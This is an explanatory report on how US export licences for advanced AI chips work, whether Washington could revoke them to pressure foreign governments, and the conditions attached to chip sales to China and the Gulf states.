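# Revoking AI chip licences as leverage over foreign governments, and what makes national AI systems dependent on them

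## What is an AI chip licence, and what would using it as leverage mean?

An AI chip licence is permission from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to a named recipient abroad for a stated use. Most of these chips are American designs, and most of the others are made using American machines or software. BIS can therefore decide whether a data centre in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur gets the hardware it has ordered.

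The US government could use a licence as leverage by revoking it, or threatening to, until a foreign government gave way on a tariff, a military base or a vote at the United Nations. Whether such a threat would work depends partly on American law. It also depends partly on engineering, because a country that can no longer buy chips still has the ones in its data centres.

### The chips and the firms that make them

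An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are data-centre versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally designed to draw images. The core of an AI computation is multiplying large grids and lists of numbers (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*), and a GPU does many of these multiplications at once. In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, began adding circuits specialised for that work. Each of the first such circuits could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add operations.

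Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by running large amounts of data through it. For a large model, this takes thousands of linked accelerators and weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as people use the model. A hospital system that summarises patient notes needs inference every day, but may never need its own country to train a model.

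A handful of companies supply each stage of production. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design accelerators in the United States but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, and it has tailored a process to Nvidia's recent chips. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor feed it data fast enough to keep it busy, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. To print the finest circuit patterns, factories need the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. American firms supply other factory equipment and the software for laying out chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not enough to shift the market much.

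So the United States controls several of these stages itself and needs other governments' help to control the rest. According to a 2025 history of the controls in The Wire China, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, the Biden administration spent months asking the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own equipment makers. The administration went ahead alone in October 2022, and the two governments agreed to follow in January 2023. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told the magazine that Japan could bear the lost sales, but "we cannot accept conflict with the United States".

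### What the licence is

The legal basis for AI chip licences is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act, the President "shall control" exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. Several of the stated purposes are military, such as keeping items out of weapons programmes and preserving American superiority. A much wider purpose is "to carry out the foreign policy of the United States", which the Act takes to cover support for democracy and human rights. The government is to use the controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and only to the extent necessary.

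The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is one of several US export statutes. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists it alongside the Arms Export Control Act and the emergency powers law that many sanctions are based on. AI chips fall under the 2018 Act because they are "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules for such goods, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

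A company that wants to ship accelerators first checks whether the EAR cover them, and then where they fall on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of controlled goods. (Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them 4A090.) Next it looks at the destination, the user and the use, which together with the classification determine whether a licence is required. If one is, the company may still be able to rely on a licence exception, a standing permission for shipments that meet set terms. Otherwise it applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy, with a presumption of denial for some destinations and case-by-case review for others.

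An approval can carry conditions. For certain chips bound for China, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps shipments at half the volume the supplier sells for use in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen its customers so that barred parties do not use the chips remotely.

The licence holder and the recipient of the chips are usually both companies. Losing a licence directly affects a foreign government only if that government owns or depends on the data centre. If a private operator serves mostly customers in other countries, the local government may care much less.

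### How the rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Most accelerators never pass through the United States on their way to a foreign buyer, and this left a gap in the controls. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. The effect was far smaller than officials had promised because, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China, suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports.

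The US responded in 2020 by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export control to certain goods made abroad with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two tests in the version for AI chips. The first concerns how the chip was made. A listed chip meets this test if it is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, or if it comes from a factory in which a "major component" is the direct product of specified American technology or software. A major component means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The second test concerns where the chip is going or who will receive it.

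The American design work in an Nvidia accelerator is enough to bring it under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even when TSMC makes it in Taiwan and a server company ships it to Malaysia. A European start-up that designed its own chip would have a better argument on that point, but the EAR would still cover the chip if it were powerful enough to be on the control list and made in a factory that relies on American machines. Switching to a non-American designer therefore does not by itself take a country out of reach of US controls.

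The destination test used to cover only certain groups of countries. It now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised the rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A shipment covered by the foreign direct product rule is subject to the EAR, so Washington may regulate it, but whether it needs a licence depends mainly on the destination and the buyer.

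### The controls since 2022, and who needs a licence now

In August 2022 the US government privately told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips now needed a licence for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do this by an is-informed letter, which imposes a requirement on one company without a published rule. A general rule followed on October 7. Nvidia then designed slower chips to fit under the limits. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to those chips and to the overseas facilities of companies with headquarters in China, and in December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the second Trump administration never enforced. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that the new administration first required a licence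 for Nvidia's H20 chip and then, in August 2025, approved sales to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

As of December 2026, advanced AI chips need a licence for destinations in three of the EAR's country groups. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sold there would end up elsewhere.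 Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud provider building in Malaysia avoids a requirement that a Malaysian competitor faces. A Chinese company needs a licence wherever it takes delivery, because that requirement depends on where the company is headquartered.

Germany and Japan are on none of these lists, so an ordinary German buyer of accelerators currently has no licence that could be revoked. To put pressure on Berlin, Washington would first have to create a licence requirement. The November rule shows that this might take little, since it lets the Secretary of Commerce designate further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Still, imposing a new requirement on an ally is more visible than cancelling a permit, and would probably have worse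 consequences for Washington.

### Denial, diversion and leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another government's decision by offering access to chips, threatening to cut it off, or cutting it off. People often use the word for anything export controls achieve, which conflates policies with different aims.

Most of the chip controls on China began as denial, which aims to keep a rival from having a capability. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, put the goal in those terms in September 2022: "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Denial works if Chinese laboratories end up with less computing power than they would otherwise have had, even if nobody in the Chinese government changes their mind.

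Preventing diversion means stopping chips sold to a permitted buyer from serving a forbidden one, through smuggling or rental. Rental was long outside the rules. In 2009, BIS took the view that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The November 2026 rule now restricts such access.

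Policing can put pressure on governments. BIS has warned that countries which tolerate evasion of the new rule may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. That is leverage by the definition above, but the demand is about the chips. A government can meet it by inspecting warehouses and checking who rents its servers, without giving up anything unrelated to the chips.

It is harder to find cases in which Washington used export controls to press a government on an unrelated matter. The nearest case in the Congressional Research Service's account involves chip-design software. In 2025 BIS told the software's makers that they would need a licence to sell in China, and in July it withdrew the requirement after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The magnets had nothing to do with chip design, so Washington does appear to have traded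 a control for a concession on another matter. But China was also withholding exports, so this could equally be called Chinese leverage over Washington. The case also involved software sales to a rival, which is quite different from cutting off an ally's supply of accelerators.

Denial and leverage need different evidence. Proof that the controls slowed a Chinese laboratory would be almost no evidence that a threat could change Saudi oil policy. The two aims can also conflict. Denial works best when the restriction stays in place whatever the other side does, while a threat made for leverage is persuasive only if compliance keeps the chips coming. Using the controls as leverage therefore means being willing to negotiate over them, whereas Sullivan told The Wire China in 2025 that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation".

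### New chips and chips already there

A licence governs a movement of goods. A country's installed base is the accelerators already working in its data centres, and the flow is the chips still arriving. Suppose a country runs 50,000 accelerators and has 20,000 more on order. If BIS revokes the licence for that order, the country won't receive the 20,000 but can still use the 50,000 it already has.

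The law does cover installed chips in some ways. Operators can need a licence to sell them to a neighbour or, under the November rule, to start renting a large volume of their computing power to Chinese companies. But operators that were already renting out that much, and that fail to get a licence within 90 days, "face future export restrictions", which would make it harder for them to get more chips.

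BIS made a similar distinction in May 2026, when it reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need licences even outside China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the agency added that bona fide data-centre operators otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". That wording leaves BIS room to change its position on servicing, which matters because spare parts and repairs are also supplied over time.

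A country's existing chips also fall behind newer ones, even while they all still work. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, measured in a number format common in AI work. If that pace continued, a country that had the best chips when it was cut off would, just under three years later, be using chips a quarter as fast as the best on sale elsewhere.

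## Can a licence be revoked for reasons that have nothing to do with the chips?

The wording of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) allows this. Section 750.8(a), in the part titled *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, makes every export licence "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". The section mentions one specific case for revocation, a licence in which someone convicted of certain offences has an interest, but it does not limit BIS to that case or require BIS to give a reason.

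The same section lets BIS stop a shipment at any stage. If the chips are already on their way, BIS can order the carrier to unload them at a port of call or bring them back. The section gives BIS no such power over chips the buyer has already received.

### The 2011 amendment

Until March 2011, BIS could revoke a licence only when it knew that someone had violated the regulations or was about to. The Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) records that BIS removed this limit. BIS explained that it also needed to be able to stop licensed exports if the government should "subsequently have an interest" in preventing them, including a foreign policy interest. BIS can therefore revoke a licence over an objection that arises after it has approved the sale, even if neither the seller nor the buyer has done anything wrong.

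BIS presented the change as a clarification. It could already withdraw licence exceptions without a violation, and it wanted the same rule for licences. It skipped public comment, saying the rule concerned military and foreign affairs.

The foreign policy interest appears only in BIS's explanation, and the regulation itself states no grounds for revocation. An exporter's lawyer could therefore argue that the interest must be in stopping this particular export, for example because the buyer has started working with a hostile army, and that a dispute over fishing rights does not count. This argument seems too weak to base a business plan on. If Washington's policy is to put pressure on the buyer's government, withholding the chips is part of that policy, and nothing in the wording rules it out.

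### Refusing an application takes more steps than revoking a licence

BIS has to do much more when it turns down an application. Under section 750.6, it must write to the applicant within five days of deciding. The letter must give the legal basis for the refusal, the specific reasons as far as national security and foreign policy allow, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant has another 45 days to appeal.

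The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review any application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite the statute and regulation that support it. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials, then if necessary to two higher bodies, and finally to the President. BIS must settle each application or refer it to the President within 90 days.

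Section 750.8 requires none of these steps for revocations. BIS may well consult the other departments before it revokes an important licence, but Part 750 does not oblige it to. So a company applying for a licence has more procedural protection than a company that already holds one, even if the holder's customer has built a data centre around the promised chips.

The 90-day limit is also flexible, because the count pauses while BIS checks on the recipient and while the State Department asks the buyer's government for assurances about how the goods will be used. BIS can therefore delay an application for some time without refusing it. This suits a government that wants to apply pressure quietly, because it has no decision to announce and the applicant has nothing to appeal.

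### How long a licence lasts and whom it binds

A licence normally lasts four years and covers a fixed quantity and value of goods, though BIS can grant a longer term, for instance for a multi-year project. A country that builds data centres in phases will probably need several licences, and BIS can block the later phases by not issuing the next licence.

The exporter usually holds the licence and is responsible for its proper use. Under section 750.7, it must tell the other parties in writing about any conditions that apply to them, and some licences require it to get written acknowledgements. Conditions bind the parties named in the licence. According to BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014), breaking one violates the EAR and can lead to administrative or criminal penalties. BIS also adds "riders", which contain only explanations or reminders.

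Under section 750.7, foreign recipients who have agreed to licence conditions remain bound by them after delivery, until the goods qualify for a licence exception or no longer need a licence. This gives BIS legal control over installed chips that the power to revoke would not. For example, BIS can forbid a data centre in Riyadh from serving certain customers for years after its last chips arrive, although enforcing that abroad may be harder.

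A licence also covers only the items listed on it. In an example from BIS's guidance, an exporter with a licence to ship equipment cannot also send the technology needed to maintain that equipment if the technology requires its own licence.

### Is-informed letters

Chip exports to many countries do not need a licence, so BIS has none to revoke. But it can use an is-informed letter to require one for particular goods or a particular customer if it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a use the regulations restrict. These uses include weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses and some supercomputers. BIS can also give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

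When Nvidia told investors about the letter it had received from the US government in August 2022, it reported that the government's concern was military use in China and Russia. The public often learns of such a letter only because the recipient is a listed company and has to tell its shareholders.

On paper, an is-informed letter is less suited than revocation to a dispute unrelated to the chips, because BIS must cite a risk in how someone will use the goods. Claiming such a risk about a German hospital network during a dispute over car tariffs would be awkward. But BIS does not have to publish its evidence, and the exporter can do little to test it. Once the letter arrives, the company must stop shipping until it gets a licence, and BIS can take its time over the application.

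### The limits in the 2018 Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows foreign policy controls only where they are necessary to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". That would rule out revoking a licence to favour an official's business partner, but it would be much harder to rule out revoking one to win a vote at the United Nations or access to a military base, since these are ordinary aims of foreign policy.

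American law used to protect existing deals more strongly. In 1985 Congress amended the Export Administration Act of 1979 so that the President could not use its foreign policy controls to block exports under an existing contract or licence, unless he certified that a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to American strategic interests. This followed disputes over embargoes on grain and pipeline equipment for the Soviet Union. The 1979 Act lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept the export regulations going under emergency powers, which allowed BIS to make its 2011 amendment. The 2018 Act replaced most of the old law without restoring that protection, so a signed contract or an issued licence no longer has it when foreign policy changes.

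### What a court could do

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets American courts strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or ignore the evidence. Section 1762 of the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from that kind of review and from the usual requirements for notice and public comment. BIS cited the second exemption in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025).

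A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute. The second argument failed at an early stage in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had put Esquel, a textile company with a factory in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, and Esquel argued that the 2018 Act did not authorise a listing for human rights reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. It held that Esquel would have to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and that Esquel was unlikely to show this. The case is a useful precedent here because the alleged forced labour had nothing to do with the technical properties of the goods Esquel was buying. It concerned a listing rather than a revoked licence, but the same exemption from ordinary review covers both.

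If BIS revokes a licence as a penalty for a violation, the 2018 Act requires notice and a hearing on the record. But eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* lists revocation under section 750.8 separately, next to temporary denial orders. BIS can therefore avoid the hearing by revoking a licence without alleging a violation, so an exporter that has followed the rules may get less of a hearing than one that has broken them.

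Under the EAR, anyone "directly and adversely" affected by an administrative action can also appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. It is unclear whether companies can appeal these revocations, because the appeal rules exclude actions under the part of the EAR that contains the list of protective measures. Even if they can appeal, BIS's decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

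The foreign buyer is in a weaker position than the exporter. It usually does not hold the licence, and if it has no presence in the United States, it has little chance of bringing a constitutional claim. It could sue the seller for failing to deliver, but contracts for controlled goods commonly excuse a seller who loses its licence. The buyer's government could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as China did about the chip controls in December 2022. But the United States maintains that the WTO has no right to judge national security measures, and since 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases.

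### What Congress is considering

Congress may soon play a larger role in chip export decisions. On December 8, 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It includes three export control bills (the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act), according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The text was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9, and both chambers were due to hold final votes after that.

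Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, Congress would have 30 days to review a licence for such chips and could block it by joint resolution, much as it can block an arms sale.

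A power to block licences would give Congress a real say over approvals, but it would not protect a buyer whose licence the President wants to cancel. It could even help the President in a negotiation, because he could tell the other government that Congress will block the chips unless that government makes a concession.

### Intel, Qualcomm and Huawei, 2024

BIS has revoked licences held by companies that it did not accuse of breaking them. On May 7, 2024 the Commerce Department revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell Huawei chips for laptops and phones. Both companies confirmed the revocations in securities filings, according to Clarke's *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*. The department explained only that it reviews its controls in light of national security and foreign policy, "taking into consideration a constantly changing threat environment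 and technological landscape", according to SiliconANGLE's *US revokes export licenses that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips* (2024).

In August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made there. Republican members of Congress then stepped up their calls for the Commerce Department to revoke Qualcomm's and Intel's licences to sell chips to Huawei, according to *Huawei's licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked* (Hawkins and Wasson, 2024). Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the revocations as key to preventing China from developing advanced AI. But Qualcomm's licence covered chips for older 4G phones, which have very little to do with advanced AI, so Washington's objection was to the customer rather than the chips.

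Qualcomm received its licence in late 2020, according to Light Reading's *US shuts Qualcomm door after Huawei has bolted*. If the licence had the usual four-year term, BIS revoked it only months before it would have expired anyway.

Neither company lost much. Qualcomm earned about $560 million from Huawei in the financial year of the revocation, according to its annual filing (Sun, 2024), and had already told investors that this business would soon end. Huawei was by then making more of its own phone chips. The case is good evidence that BIS can end a licence overnight without alleging a violation, but we can learn little from it about leverage, since Washington does not appear to have offered to restore the licences in return for anything.

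### The Korean and Taiwanese plants in China, 2025

The second case involved manufacturing equipment instead of finished chips, and companies from friendly countries. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have factories in China that use American machines. When Washington restricted exports of such machines to China in October 2022, it gave the companies temporary waivers. A year later BIS made the two Korean companies' permissions open-ended, after working closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It did so through "validated end-user" status, which lets suppliers ship approved items to a named factory without applying for a licence each time.

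These permissions lasted about two years. In September 2025, BIS published a rule removing three factories from the list, effective December 31: Samsung's, SK Hynix's and one that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. It told TSMC directly that its permission was also being withdrawn, because it had never published that company's status. Hawkins and Lee (2025), in *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*, report that BIS described the permissions as loopholes that put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage". So BIS publicly gave a commercial reason for withdrawing permissions from allies' companies, whatever security concerns it also had. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, objected that Washington had turned export controls into a tool.

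BIS expected the change for the Korean companies' factories to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year, and American officials said they meant to keep the factories running. They introduced an annual licence. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, and DIGITIMES reports that TSMC did too. Hawkins and Lee note that chip factories need regular imports, from spare parts to chemicals. Under a yearly permit, much of a factory's future therefore depends on a US government decision every December.

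On December 9, 2026 the two Korean companies were still waiting for their 2027 permits, according to the Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박*. The uncertainty had apparently already cost the United States something. SK Hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm had planned to spend $45 billion on two memory-chip factories in New York, and to raise the money by expanding production at the former Intel plant in Dalian. Washington was slow to approve the equipment for Dalian, and Solidigm reportedly dropped the New York plan. (Solidigm's own position is that it had not settled on any plan.)

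Washington was also pressing Korean chipmakers to invest in America and pursuing tariffs over Korea's alleged overcapacity. 권 does not report that anyone made the permits conditional on either. But such a bargain is much easier to propose when permits are yearly than when they are open-ended, because Washington already has to decide each year whether to renew them.

### Other governments with a similar power

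Governments outside the United States can revoke export licences too. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's lithography machines, and at the start of 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for shipping some of them to China. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023, and South Korea can control exports of the memory that AI chips need. The US government can press these governments to follow its policy. The MATCH Act is meant to bring Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment for China up to the American level.

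China has also drafted a rule that would require a licence to export a technique for bonding memory wafers, which could let Beijing block patent deals that Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly made with a Chinese memory maker (Downing, 2026, *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*). Taiwan has come closest to revoking a licence for reasons unrelated to the chips. In 2025, it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there.

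## What political and commercial conditions have been attached to chip exports?

Washington can set terms before chips ship, so it rarely has to revoke a licence to get something in return. Since January 2025 it has tied chip exports, or planned to tie them, to security standards, investment in the United States, a share of the sales revenue and the buyer's dealings with Chinese customers. Some of these terms are in published regulations, which bind every exporter. Others are in individual licences, which outsiders seldom see, or in agreements between governments. A company that breaks a licence condition violates American law, but a government that goes back on an investment promise risks only whatever Washington decides to do next.

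### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule exempted the United States and 18 partner countries from licensing and kept a presumption of denial for a group that included China, Russia and North Korea. Most other countries were in a middle group.

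For this middle group, BIS planned to approve licence applications by default until a country had used up a fixed allocation of chips, and to refuse them after that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Each country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 was equivalent to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A company could also buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's limit. The Carnegie article argues for cutting that figure to about 300, because a buyer with several shell companies could have built up a large stock without review.

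The Bureau of Industry and Security measured the allocations in total processing performance (TPP) instead of counting chips. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000. A faster chip therefore used up more of an allocation, so a country could not get round its limit by waiting for the next generation of chips.

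The rule also put conditions on cloud companies. An American or allied company could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, but only if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. Companies headquartered in the United States also had to keep half of their chips there. The Carnegie article defends the general idea of keeping most computing power in the United States but calls the 7% limit largely pointless, given the other security requirements. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models.

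Most of these were security conditions, and BIS wrote them into a regulation. The offer to double a country's allocation had a wider purpose, which the Carnegie article describes as leverage over "geopolitical swing states". These countries would get more chips if they adopted American technology standards and protections. Each country would have had its own agreement, so two governments in the same group could have had different obligations.

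The rule did not mention the possibility of a country moving up into the exempt group. The Carnegie article recommends that any successor rule openly offer this but leave the required reforms unspecified, so that Washington keeps its bargaining power. That seems hard to do well, because a government deciding whether to rewrite its investment laws or break with a Chinese supplier will want to know what it gets in return.

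Friendly governments, including India and Israel, complained about the grouping almost at once. Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were all in the middle group. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters to most of the world relied on an announcement that BIS would not enforce its licence requirement. The announcement did not help companies headquartered in China, because the requirement for them was older than the Diffusion Rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) pointed out.

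Since BIS never enforced the caps, we can't tell from the rule whether any government would have changed its policies to get a larger one. The complaints suggest that governments cared about how they were ranked, although some may have been more offended by the ranking than concerned about the cap.

### The Gulf agreements

The Carnegie article also considers a different approach it calls "bilateral horse-trading". Washington would negotiate with each government separately and could ask for almost anything in return for chips, including lower tariffs, higher military spending, divestment from China or lighter regulation of American technology companies. This is much closer to using chips as leverage over unrelated matters than anything in the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration has come closest to this approach in its agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

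Both countries had needed licences since 2023, partly because the Biden administration feared that chips sold there would end up in China. The administration spent months helping to broker a deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. But the US and Emirati governments failed to reach a broader agreement, and the Carnegie article reports that Microsoft and the Emiratis were frustrated by the wait for licences.

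The Trump administration both asked for and offered more. During the President's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. The UAE agreed to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to protect American technology against diversion. It also promised to build, finance or invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Two months earlier, it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

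In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The same week, Saudi Arabia raised its own investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company could buy more computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to its whole country without an agreement.

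The security and reporting terms apply to the companies that receive the chips, and BIS can enforce them through the licensing system. The investment promises are commercial, and the governments made them in side agreements and announcements. The Emirati promise of matching data centres is explicitly about AI infrastructure, but the larger pledges cover many industries. Both governments also had other reasons to please Washington, including arms sales and security guarantees, so the $1.4 trillion can't be treated as the price of the chips.

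A ten-year investment pledge is also hard to verify before the first shipment leaves, but Washington doesn't have to settle the matter then. A five-gigawatt campus takes years to fill, and Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule restored the older licence requirements for the country groups that include both Gulf states. If Emirati investment falls short, BIS can slow the next licence without touching chips that have already arrived.

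The Carnegie article supports hard bargaining in the Gulf. It recommends that Washington ask the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries, and it suggests asking India to lower trade barriers and switch from Russian to American oil and gas. It opposes bargaining this way with every country, mainly because the State and Commerce Departments have few people who can judge what each country would give up. Dozens of simultaneous negotiations could leave licences unprocessed and halt exports by accident. Washington might also settle for too little. Trading advanced chips for larger purchases of soybeans might please American farmers, but the article argues that this is probably not the best use of the leverage.

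### Paying for a licence

In August 2025 the administration approved sales to China of two weaker AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive the share but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The Congressional Research Service identifies two legal problems with taking a percentage of the proceeds from chip exports. First, the Constitution's Export Clause forbids federal taxes and duties on exports. It allows user fees, but a user fee must bear some relation to what the government does for the person paying it. BIS does about the same work on an application whether the chips sell for $1 million or $1 billion, so a percentage of the proceeds looks much more like a tax. Second, the 2018 export control law prohibits BIS from charging fees for considering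 or issuing export licences.

The government could argue that the Export Clause doesn't apply, because it protects goods "exported from any State" and an H20 shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China never leaves an American state. This argument would not get around the ban on licence fees, which depends on what BIS charges for, not the chip's route. The administration could perhaps say that the companies had offered the money voluntarily, but that would be awkward because they offered it to get a licence.

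The White House said at the time that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. The administration's later arrangement for the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, looks like an attempt to avoid both problems. Under the January 2026 rule, chips bound for China cannot go there directly from Taiwan. They must first pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive, according to Tang and Tran (2026) in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. The payment is therefore an import duty, which the Constitution allows, and BIS charges nothing for the licence.

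This legal position is better but not perfect. The chips enter the United States only to leave again, so a court might look at the arrangement as a whole and decide that it taxes exports. Routing the chips through America also weakens the argument that the Export Clause doesn't cover them, because they now leave from an American state. The testing gives the detour a security purpose. The rule in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to confirm that every shipment matches the technical description in the licence application.

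It is unclear who would bring such a case. Nvidia and AMD would rather pay a quarter of the price than lose the Chinese market, and a company that sues the department deciding its licences risks having them refused. Congress could settle the matter by legislating.

The H200 rule contains several other conditions that protect American customers. The exporter must certify that the sales will not materially delay orders in the United States. It must also show that they will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users, according to the Federal Register (2026). These commercial terms appear in the same list as checks against military use. For security, applicants must name any remote users located in, or with a parent company headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

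Tang and Tran doubt that BIS can verify much of this inside China, where buyers can move the chips after import and hide behind shell companies. They cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. By another estimate they cite, the H20 was one-sixth as powerful as the H200.

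According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials worry about exchanging national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, and point out that the US government used to refuse when China tried to negotiate on those terms. Their concern is reasonable, because a 25% tariff doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military, and if a chip wouldn't help the military, there needs to be some other reason to control it. The main argument for the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, but Tang and Tran find no sign that the policy has changed China's effort to replace those chips.

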